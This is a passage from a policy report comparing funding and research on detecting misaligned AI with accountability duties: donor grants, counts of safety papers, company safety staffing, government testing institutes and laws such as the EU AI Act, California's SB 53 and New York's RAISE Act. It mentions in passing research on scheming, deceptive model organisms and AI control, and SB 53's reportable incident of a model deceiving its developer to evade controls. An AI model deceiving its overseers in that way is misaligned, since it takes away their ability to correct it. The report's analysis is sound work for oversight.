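In this small part of the list, governance institutes received about 100 times as much as measurement projects. The two small grants are easy to classify, but the titles of the two large ones don't show what the institutes would study. Oxford researchers could use the money to draft a liability law, compare companies' safety frameworks or work out how inspectors should run evaluations.

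In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that Caleb Watney would build a team of grantmakers and "policy entrepreneurs" for US AI policy, while its existing governance team concentrated on international policy. This may increase funding for accountability, but it is too early to tell. The US team could support public testing or faster government adoption of AI as easily as a duty to stop.

### Donors with ties to AI companies

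The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case of a new donor whose wealth depends on a developer. It is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs its AI resilience team. The bulletin shows it giving nothing to AI safety in 2025 and perhaps $250 million in 2026, an estimate based on the $130 million it had already announced. Its resilience work covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. All four areas could include some accountability work, but none is dedicated to it.

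Other donors expect much more money of this kind. Coefficient Giving is growing partly to prepare the field for a potential wave of new philanthropic funding, though it is unsure how much will come or when. The $40 billion in the headline of Smith's (2026) interview with its chief executive, Alexander Berger, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, refers to philanthropy in general, and AI safety would get only some of it. The Long-Term Future Fund, a source of small grants, is closing. Its successor is a bet on the same wave, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, and has a seed grant of about $1 million.

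The new donors' connections to developers raise the question of whether they will favour detection, but most of the money is still to come. Existing donors do not fit a simple pattern. Longview reported supporting both sides. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* mentions grants for US policy advocacy and for groups that evaluate AI capabilities, among more than 50 projects in 2025, but does not show how the money was split between advocacy and evaluation.

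### Tallinn's priorities

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds the grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His published priorities favour accountability more openly than those of any other donor here. According to the bulletin's summary, he wants to support efforts to restrict AI through certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees and off-switches. Speed limits, veto committees and off-switches serve the duty to stop, liability laws serve the duty to pay, and labelling serves the duty to tell. Certification could serve several duties. None of the six measures is mainly about testing models.

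He also wants to support uses of AI he considers positive, including healthcare technology and tools that assist human intelligence, as well as safety specifications and controls built into hardware.

Twelve recommenders helped Tallinn choose grants in 2025. Each estimated how much good additional money would do at each organisation, and Tallinn decided how much weight to give each recommender. The process favours organisations that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, of which roughly $29 million was for AI.

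Tallinn will also fund the 2026 round, in which the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million. Recommendations are due in the autumn. Not all of the money will go to AI, because the fund has added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

### Sorting the 2025 grants by duty

The fund's 2025 list is detailed enough to test whether Tallinn's grants match his priorities. It gives an amount and a purpose for every recipient, but the purpose is always some form of "general support", so the stated purposes alone don't show whether any of the money is for detecting dangerous AI or for holding developers to account.

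The table below groups the 22 recommendations of $500,000 or more for AI and related work by what each organisation mainly does. Together they are worth $19.9 million, or 58% of the round. The table leaves out two biosecurity projects and a fertility company that also received more than $500,000. The assignments are judgements based on each organisation's best-known work.

| What the recipient mainly works on | Recipients | Amount ($ million) | Share |
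|---|---|---|---|
| Find out | Palisade Research, METR | 1.68 | 8% |
| Tell | Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, CivAI | 1.38 | 7% |
| Stop | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 1.61 | 8% |
| Pay | None | 0 | 0% |
| Laws that combine several duties | AI Policy Institute, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode | 2.92 | 15% |
| Alignment research, in neither class | PIBBSS, ACS Research, Eisenstat Research Program | 2.31 | 12% |
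| Cannot be classified | AI Futures Project, Lightcone Infrastructure, RAND's technology and security centre, GovAI and seven others | 9.99 | 50% |

Half the money cannot be classified as funding either detection or accountability. Some of these organisations do several kinds of work, such as RAND's centre, which studies both security policy and technical questions. Others support the whole field, such as Lightcone, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong. The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts, which might lead a government to act or a developer to run more tests.

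In the other half, accountability received more than detection. Work on stopping dangerous AI, or on laws that combine several duties, received $4.5 million, while work on detecting it received $1.7 million. The 2024 analysis of Open Philanthropy would suggest the opposite.

Accountability's lead is fairly sensitive to how the grants are classified. The unclassified row includes RAND's centre and FAR AI, a research group whose work includes testing models for weaknesses. Counting both as detection would raise detection's total to $3.6 million, still less than accountability's. But if the AI Policy Institute, which polls the public about AI and campaigns for regulation, were also moved to the unclassified row, accountability would fall to $2.9 million and detection would be ahead.

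Funding for the duty to stop also depends on one grant, $1,607,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which once did mathematical research on AI and now campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. Three recommenders on a track focused on freedom accounted for $1,561,000 of the grant, and the six on the main track accounted for the other $46,000. With different people on the smaller panel, the "stop" row could have been almost empty.

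Much of that grant, $1,392,000, was also a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if the institute raised the same amount from other donors. Matching pledges made up $9.7 million of the whole round, so the organisations may have received less from him than the table shows. The same condition applied to detection groups. For METR, which evaluates models, $428,000 of the $548,000 depended on outside donations.

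Liability laws are on Tallinn's list of priorities, but no organisation in the table works mainly on developer liability. The closest in the full round is probably Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a small legal group that received $150,000. OAISIS, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, received $251,000, and the Secure AI Project, which works on AI legislation, had received $520,000 in an early grant. Adding all three would bring identifiable accountability work to about $5.5 million, or 16% of the round.

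Tallinn's preferences have a limited effect on the field because his fund is small. If Coefficient Giving spent only 1% of an expected $1 billion on duties to stop or pay, that would be $10 million, nearly twice the $5.5 million. It may already spend much more. The lack of a breakdown of its policy grants is therefore the largest gap in any estimate of philanthropic funding for accountability.

### Political money

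Grant lists also leave out most political spending. US charities may not support election candidates, and tax law limits how much they may lobby, so donors who want a particular AI law to pass often have to give through other kinds of organisation or as individuals. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which received $772,000 in Tallinn's 2025 round, is one of the few lobbying groups in these figures. The Center for AI Safety itself is a separate research charity.

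Foundations' grant databases probably make donors look more inclined towards detection than they are. An evaluation is an ordinary charitable project and appears in these databases, while a campaign for a duty to stop may be funded elsewhere.

Some money is also spent opposing accountability for AI developers. Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 describes how a well-organised lobby against AI safety regulation emerged, and political groups on both sides have since raised money for US elections, some of it from AI companies and their investors. A full account of funding for accountability would have to subtract the spending against it. Evaluations have critics, but they have not faced an opposing campaign on nearly that scale.

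## What AI companies and academics publish on safety

Papers are easier to classify than grants because readers can check the classification against the title and abstract. Several groups have counted AI safety papers since 2024 and found plenty of work on detection and little or none on accountability. But most looked in places where accountability research rarely appears.

### Three companies up to July 2024

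The oldest of these counts, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), covers only companies. It found 80 papers on safe AI that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the category that fitted it best.

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
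| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Control of untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

Human feedback researchers train models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Robustness researchers try to keep a system reliable when it gets unusual inputs or is attacked. A model organism is a simple AI that researchers deliberately make deceptive, or flawed in some other way, to study it.

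Interpretability and safety evaluations together make up 28 of the 80 papers, or 35%. Counting papers on power-seeking, honesty and model organisms as detection too would raise the total to 35, or 44%. That total is probably too high. Honesty research includes lie detectors, which are detection work, but also methods for making models more honest, which are not. Some power-seeking research tries to design agents that have less reason to seek power.

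Most of the other 45 papers were about human feedback, which is a form of alignment training and so belongs to neither class. It is also close to ordinary product development. Delaney and colleagues point out that human feedback began as a safety technique and also made AI systems much more helpful.

The study contains no accountability papers because it covered only technical research on building safe systems. It left out even technical work that supports governance, such as ways of making dangerous models harder to steal, and would not have counted an OpenAI employee's paper on who should pay when an AI causes harm.

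The study's count of detection papers may be too low. It looked for certain keywords in titles and for papers that the companies listed on their own websites. In *IAPS*, a post sharing the study on the forum LessWrong, Stein-Perlman (2024) called paper counts "crude" because they don't measure quality. In the comments, Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, estimated that the study had missed about half of the company's interpretability output. He named three missing papers and two long blog posts. He added two more papers, arguing that the interpretability category should be as broad as the human feedback category.

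Oscar Delaney replied that adding papers by hand for one company would make the count inconsistent, which is a fair reason to leave the published figures alone. Adding all seven papers would raise interpretability from 24% to 30% of the total, and detection on the narrow reading from 35% to 40%. Anthropic alone wrote about two thirds of the interpretability papers.

### Companies and universities up to March 2025

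*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure, O'Reilly and Rosenblat, covers more institutions and a longer period. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They classified 1,178 of these, about 12%, as safety and reliability research. Companies wrote 383 of the safety papers and universities wrote 795.

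Their definition of safety includes policy research and research on AI systems already in use, so it can cover work on accountability. They found that companies' safety papers increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Policy and governance remained a low priority for the companies throughout.

Their categories make it hard to estimate what share of the research is about detection. "Testing and evaluation" includes audits as well as ordinary performance benchmarks. "Alignment" covers training methods but also research on deception and power-seeking, some of which is detection work.

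Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search that comes closer to accountability. They searched titles and abstracts for terms related to disclosure and auditing, such as "model cards" (short documents describing a model and its limits), "audits" and "testing standards". They found seven papers from companies and 15 from universities, after crediting each institution for its share of the authors. For example, a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

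Counted the same way, companies had written 1,527 papers on generative AI and universities 3,578. Disclosure and auditing made up about 0.5% of the companies' papers and 0.4% of the universities', so companies did not neglect this rare kind of research more than academics did. Even if all 22 disclosure and auditing papers belonged to the safety group, they would make up only about 3% of it.

The keywords identify accountability work only roughly. They would miss a paper on liability or whistleblowers that never mentioned audits, and they would include a paper on better auditing software, which is detection work. So the 22 papers are reasonable evidence that these institutions publish little on disclosure, but weak evidence of how much they publish on duties to stop or pay.

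The paper also found little research on what happens after release. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Such research could help hold developers to account by showing that a product has harmed someone. But companies hold the records of how people use their products, and outside researchers see only fragments. Strauss and colleagues propose giving accredited auditors access to more of these records, with some legal protection for companies that share them.

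Company papers also have influence out of proportion to their number. In the sample, they averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers. If companies concentrate on alignment and testing, other researchers are likely to build on that work.

### The main conferences up to 2026

In 2026 an independent team had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. The model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety research.

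Safety papers grew from 0.3% of all papers at these conferences in 2019 (nine papers) to 1.5% in 2023 and 6.1% in 2025. The share so far in 2026 is 8.3% (999 of 11,979 papers), with NeurIPS still to come. Interpretability has the most papers over the whole period, with 657, followed by alignment training with 457, while policy and governance has 26.

Silva and Oduro (2026) did a similar count in *Whose Safety?* to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. They used 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences (the three above, four others on AI and language, and three on AI ethics). They classed 2,182 as safety research, and none of those named Black communities. Safety research's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%.

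Both counts sort safety papers into specific topics, so they can be regrouped. In the table below, the narrow reading of detection covers interpretability and evaluations. For the two conference counts, the wide reading adds monitoring, research on scheming and deception, model organisms, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

| Count | Safety papers | Detection, narrow reading | Detection, wide reading | Policy and governance |
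|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues, 2022 to mid-2024 | 80 | 35% | 44% | Not covered |
| Three conferences, 2019 to 2026 | 2,328 | 31% | 47% | 1.1% |
| Silva and Oduro, ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 | 2,182 | 40% | 61% | 1.0% |

Detection makes up between a third and three fifths of safety research, depending on which count is used and how it is interpreted. Most of the variation comes from red-teaming, which accounts for 422 of the papers in Silva and Oduro's count. Much of this red-teaming probably concerns human misuse, since "attacks" and "jailbreak" (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) are among the most common terms for harm in the abstracts of safety papers.

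Little of the detection work looks directly for misaligned AI. The three-conference count includes 34 papers on scheming and deception, and Silva and Oduro count 14. The body of interpretability research is far larger, but interpretability is not yet a dependable check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies, reports that reviewers questioned the companies' reliance on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". The index advises Anthropic to treat prevention as seriously as detection. This is not necessarily a call for accountability, since prevention could mean better training as easily as a duty to stop.

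Interpretability and monitoring, which Silva and Oduro count as one group, fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. The 2020 share is based on only 34 safety papers, 19 of them in this group. If five of those 19 had been about something else, the share would have been 41%. The number of papers in the group rose to about 417 in 2025, but safety research as a whole grew faster.

As chatbots spread, researchers moved towards attacking and constraining language models. Work on policy and governance stayed tiny. The yearly figures do not show researchers turning from detection to accountability. They also do not show whether detection as a whole lost ground, because they combine red-teaming, which is detection, with defences against attacks, which are not.

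The two conference counts also support each other less than they seem to, because both include ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, both used DeepSeek language models to classify papers, and their topic lists are nearly the same. Silva and Oduro did check their results with a model from another developer. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper for it to count, though much of this agreement could have arisen by chance. When the models disagreed, one of the authors judged the paper and sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases.

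The definition of safety makes a bigger difference. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers on safety and ethics at twelve conferences, using a broad definition that included making ordinary AI systems more reliable. Of 1,882 papers that they had called safety research, Silva and Oduro's system put only 27% under safety, with 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. Adding reliability research to the safety total would lower detection's share, because most of it is about making systems work better.

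Companies wrote a small part of the conference research. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference count, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies contributed to at most 10% of the papers.

Charitable donors also have less direct influence on conference papers than on the specialist safety organisations they fund. Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers, twelve times as many as the next philanthropic funder. But only about 16% of the 2026 papers had a known link to any safety organisation or funder, compared with five of the nine papers in 2019. The team estimated that it missed about a tenth of the links to organisations, too few to change the result much. Most of the growth in the number of papers has come from researchers outside the safety organisations, who may choose a topic because reviewers like it or because it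 needs little equipment.

### Accountability research under other headings

Much research on accountability falls under AI ethics. Silva and Oduro also classified 4,226 papers on AI ethics, which they define as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Of these, 194 were on accountability and transparency, 183 on governance and law, and 178 on auditing, a total of 555 papers, or 13%.

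Many of the 555 papers would not count as accountability work here. An audit for algorithmic bias is detection, and a paper on how to document a dataset is closer to disclosure. The best candidates are 140 papers on regulation and standards and 70 on contestability and recourse, meaning ways for people to challenge a decision or have it put right. Together they total 210, ten times the 21 papers that Silva and Oduro filed under policy and governance within safety.

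Their definitions explain part of this difference, because they classify most research on harm from present-day systems as ethics. Most of the 210 papers are therefore unlikely to be about misaligned AI, though some of their ideas could still apply to it. For instance, a rule that makes a company pay when its hiring software discriminates might also work when its AI agent steals passwords. But lawyers would have to settle how to assign blame when nobody at the company intended the behaviour.

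The two kinds of research also appear at different conferences. About 97% of the safety papers were at the machine-learning and language conferences, while the three ethics conferences published only 63 of them. Anyone who counts only the three main machine-learning conferences will miss most of what the ethics conferences publish on governance.

These counts exclude law journals and most reports from policy institutes. Legal scholars are more likely to publish an article on AI liability in a law review than at NeurIPS, where it would have little chance of acceptance. The figure of about 1% for policy and governance is therefore a fair estimate of their share of machine-learning research, but much too low for research on AI as a whole.

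The ethics literature also collects different evidence. In Silva and Oduro's count, 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements and about 1% used evidence from study participants, compared with 69% and 10% of ethics papers. Ethics papers were also six times as likely to draw on systems already in use. A court deciding whether a company should pay would need this sort of evidence, since a benchmark score cannot show that a particular person was hurt.

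Roytburg and Miller found that over 80% of collaborations in AI safety and AI ethics stayed within one field, and that the links between the fields depended on a small number of authors. This is a practical problem for accountability because someone drafting a duty to stop needs to know which test results could reliably trigger it, and the people who understand the tests mostly write papers with each other.

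### Work that never becomes a paper

Companies do not publish all their research, and they have more reason to withhold some kinds than others. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability findings are fairly safe to share, but that research on resisting attacks could help attackers. If a company carried out 20 projects of each kind and published 16 on interpretability but only eight on resisting attacks, it would appear from its papers to do twice as much interpretability research. Counts of company papers could therefore overstate the share of research that goes to detection.

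Other omissions have the opposite effect. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents that accompany new models, where companies describe many of their safety tests. Staff may also spend months on evaluations that the company never publishes. Some accountability work is invisible too, such as drafting a safety framework or setting up a channel for whistleblowers. It is hard to tell which omission matters most.

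Companies may also be publishing less. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that the institutions in their sample published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They mention reports that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. DeepMind had also become responsible for Google's Gemini products, so its researchers may have had less time to write papers.

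*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to judge, from titles alone, whether 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind were about safety. The safety share had been rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. But Anthropic may have kept up its safety research while writing more about its products. According to the essay, a blog post on a company's front page is also not equivalent to an entry in DeepMind's index of papers.

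### Staff, money and computing power

Staff numbers would be a more direct measure of effort than papers. A summary of Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gives a rough estimate of 373 full-time safety staff at four companies, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of over 11,000. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

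This is one journalist's estimate from outside the companies, and it depends on who counts as safety staff. An engineer who improves human feedback might count as working on safety or on the product. The total also does not separate people who test models from people who decide what happens after a bad result, so it does not show whether anyone at a company has the authority to stop a release.

Published spending figures rarely separate out safety. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and development, $2.7 billion on computing to run its models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff. Its breakdown doesn't list safety separately, and neither do its breakdowns for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they went public.

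Even complete safety budgets would be a poor way to compare detection with accountability. An interpretability team needs access to models and a lot of computing power, while a legal scholar can write a paper on strict liability with almost none of either. If a company spent $50 million on interpretability and $1 million on legal research, the $1 million could still pay for several legal scholars. Accountability becomes expensive when someone has to enforce a rule or delay a product, and a company would not record those costs as research.

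Computing power is the only resource for which a leading company has promised a specific safety share. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence over the next four years (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Because that amount was fixed, it would be 2% of the company's computing power if the total later grew tenfold. A group led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio went further in 2024 and called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

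It is hard to tell from a company's accounts whether it is keeping such a promise. Gan reports that, according to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending was for uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include training new models, so the safety share could be anything from almost nothing to a substantial fraction. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan's own model gives safety research 5%, but that figure is assumed for a scenario, not measured.

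An outside inspector would struggle to produce a better number. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but they cannot easily tell whether the training is for safety, and some safety research also makes models more capable.

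## What governments fund and what their laws require

Government budgets are easier to check than company accounts because officials have to publish them and ask legislatures for the money. Most public money labeled AI safety funds institutes that study and test models. Laws have to be considered separately from budgets because a legislature can order a developer to stop or to pay while spending almost nothing.

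### The testing institutes and their budgets

Britain spends the most. The government's 2025 spending review gave the AI Security Institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT gets £1.2bn boost to fund cross-department digital priorities*. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose published research plans cover the four years to 2029/30. Over four years, £240 million is £60 million a year, or about $80 million. This is consistent with AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about an eighth of the British budget.

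The British institute studies what advanced AI can do, and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. It also gives grants. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million fund for outside research on AI security, and that July it announced more than £15 million for the Alignment Project, which the institute leads. Alignment research is neither detection nor accountability, so the institute does more than detection, but the two funds together equal only about 8% of £240 million. British law does not require developers to hand over a model or wait for the institute's assessment, and they give it access voluntarily.

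The American centre is much smaller, and its purpose has changed. In 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. In a letter asking for more money, House members (2026) wrote that Congress had given the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for the centre.

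The administration wants to increase this sharply in the 2027 fiscal year. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows the centre's budget rising from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee hearing briefing, gives a total of $27 million. The NIST officials seem to have assigned the whole $17 million increase in the agency's AI budget to the centre, while the committee left out just under $1 million of routine adjustments.

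About $11 million of the new money would go to evaluating American and foreign models for their abilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations, and to promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". Nearly all the increase is therefore for detection. The administration wants to expand this work while cutting NIST's overall budget, excluding one-off projects chosen by Congress, by about 28%.

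In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Republicans hope to pass it before Democrats take control of the House in January, and Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) gives the proposed budget as $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That would be ten times the present budget, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. IFP, a think tank, has argued that the centre could close its funding gap for the price of one F-35A fighter jet.

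Canada and Australia have smaller institutes. Canada's mainly does research, while Australia's tests models, shares findings and advises regulators. The field-wide dataset already includes both budgets.

The European AI Office is different because it enforces the EU's AI Act as well as studying models. The European Commission pays the office's staff, more than 125 people in 2025, as part of its own administration, so no single budget line shows the cost of AI safety. The dataset lists $9.8 million for the office, which is close to the value of one 2025 tender of about €9 million for outside experts to help the Commission assess dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

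| Body | Published money | Rough amount per year | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million | $80 million | Tests and advises |
| US CAISSI | $10 million for fiscal 2026 | $10 million | Tests and advises |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | $7 million | Researches and advises |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million over four years | $5 million | Tests and advises |
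| EU AI Office | About €9 million for outside experts, plus staff | Not separable | Can demand information, test models, order changes and fine |

The four institutes that can only test and advise cost about $102 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. Britain pays nearly four fifths of the $102 million. Only the EU pays officials who can both examine a model and penalise its developer.

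### Test results that stay inside government

Government testing is less useful, even for detecting danger, if nobody outside government learns the results. In June, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told the American centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The centre had no permanent head in November, and according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

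Critics told AP that the centre might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Both could happen. A bigger budget would buy better tests, but they would help less where warnings get discounted if the people reading the results had reasons to play them down.

According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), an executive order on frontier models lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the government's assessments with AI developers and researchers. Secrecy can be sensible, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into servers would help attackers. But if officials found a dangerous flaw and did not tell the developer, managers who had not found it themselves would still release the model.

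The centre's priorities also have little to do with misalignment. NIST (2026) listed them in March as spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, securing the deployment of American AI and protecting it from adversaries. Testing for security flaws could reveal misaligned behaviour, but none of these aims would lead the centre to look for it.

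AP compares CAISSI's work with car safety regulation. The US car safety regulator crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers have to meet. CAISSI runs tests, but it no longer publishes the results and has no power to set binding standards.

### The laws, sorted by duty

The most detailed law is the EU's AI Act, which has special rules for general-purpose models, those that can do many kinds of task. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

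California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The table shows how these laws and some related rules cover the four duties. The EU's ban on "nudification" systems, which make fake sexual images of real people, is an example of an outright prohibition, though it has little to do with misalignment.

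| Duty | Rule | Who enforces it | Sanction | In force | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out | EU AI Act: evaluate models and assess risks | EU AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Information requests |
| Find out | Illinois SB 315: annual audits | Illinois | None before the audits begin | Audits from 2028 | None |
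| Find out | White House accord: internal controls and an outside auditor | Nobody | None | Signed 29 September 2026 | Voluntary |
| Tell | EU AI Act: report serious incidents | EU AI Office | As above | As above | Developers have filed reports |
| Tell | California SB 53: publish a safety framework, report incidents | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | No known penalty |
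| Tell | New York RAISE Act: publish a safety framework, report incidents | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | 1 January 2027 | None |
| Stop | EU AI Act: restrict, withdraw or recall a model on request | EU AI Office | As above | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | None |
| Stop | California SB 53: follow the company's own framework | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | No known penalty |
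| Stop | EU ban on nudification systems | National authorities and the AI Office | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | 2 December 2026 | None |
| Pay | EU product liability: compensate people whom defective products injure | Courts | Damages | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | None |

The "pay" row covers only compensation, because fines are penalties for breaking other duties. Many rules in the table require developers to test their models or tell others about them, and most of the other rules come from the EU.

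The White House accord is the weakest of these measures. Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and called it "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Courts cannot enforce these promises, and an auditor who objected to a release could not prevent it.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its promises can catch managers who cut testing from six weeks to two. A yearly audit is less useful against a single launch decision, because the auditor may arrive months after it.

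Two California bills from 2025 deal with the people who check AI systems. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would make audits more trustworthy, but the bill would not set consequences for a bad audit result. SB 813, as first drafted, would let state-approved private bodies certify models, and developers could use the certificate as a defence if sued over an injury.

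SB 813 therefore links detection to weaker liability. In the earlier algebra, managers released when the chance of misalignment was below 8%, and a misaligned release was worth −400 to them. If half of that loss came from lawsuits and a certificate removed it, a misaligned release would be worth −200 and the threshold would rise to about 13%. The bill would make the public safer only if certification lowered the chance of misalignment by enough to offset the higher threshold. The strongest response the bill offers to a failed check is withdrawing the certificate.

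### Who can hold back a release

Among these laws already in force, only the AI Act gives an official the power to take a general-purpose model off the market. The AI Office can ask for documents, run its own evaluations of a model and then request measures from the developer, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A developer that refuses can face the full fine.

The AI Office could use this power on all three routes, but developers do not need its permission to launch. The office has to learn about the problem and build a case, which may take longer than the two weeks the hypothetical company had left.

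An EU code of practice adds an earlier check. Developers that sign it promise to define acceptable systemic risk in advance and to proceed with a model only if it meets that standard. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. A written threshold makes it harder to explain away a bad result, though each developer writes its own and judges whether its model meets it.

SB 53 relies even more on the company. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that has promised to hold back a model after a certain test result could pay a penalty for releasing it. This improves on a purely voluntary framework. But the company can change its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law also does not require any particular limit, so a company can lower its risk of a violation by keeping its promises vague.

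SB 53 also defines narrowly what companies must report. One kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. But the law excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. If the invented company's testers had designed their trials that way, its managers could argue that they had nothing to report, even though the transcripts were likely the best warning anyone would get before launch.

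The law protects employees who handle these risks when they tell the authorities they are concerned about serious danger. But if the company followed its own framework, the attorney general might have no violation to pursue.

### What California and New York took out

California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and banned the release of any that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September that year. He objected that it covered models because of their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 followed many of their recommendations on transparency.

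| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but the company must follow its own framework |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
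| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

The legislature kept the duty to report, with a longer deadline, but dropped the main duty to stop. It also dropped the yearly independent audits, which weakened detection somewhat. A mid-2025 draft of SB 53 would have restored the audits from 2030, but the final law does not include them.

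New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amended law is much closer to SB 53. It drops the ban and lowers the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

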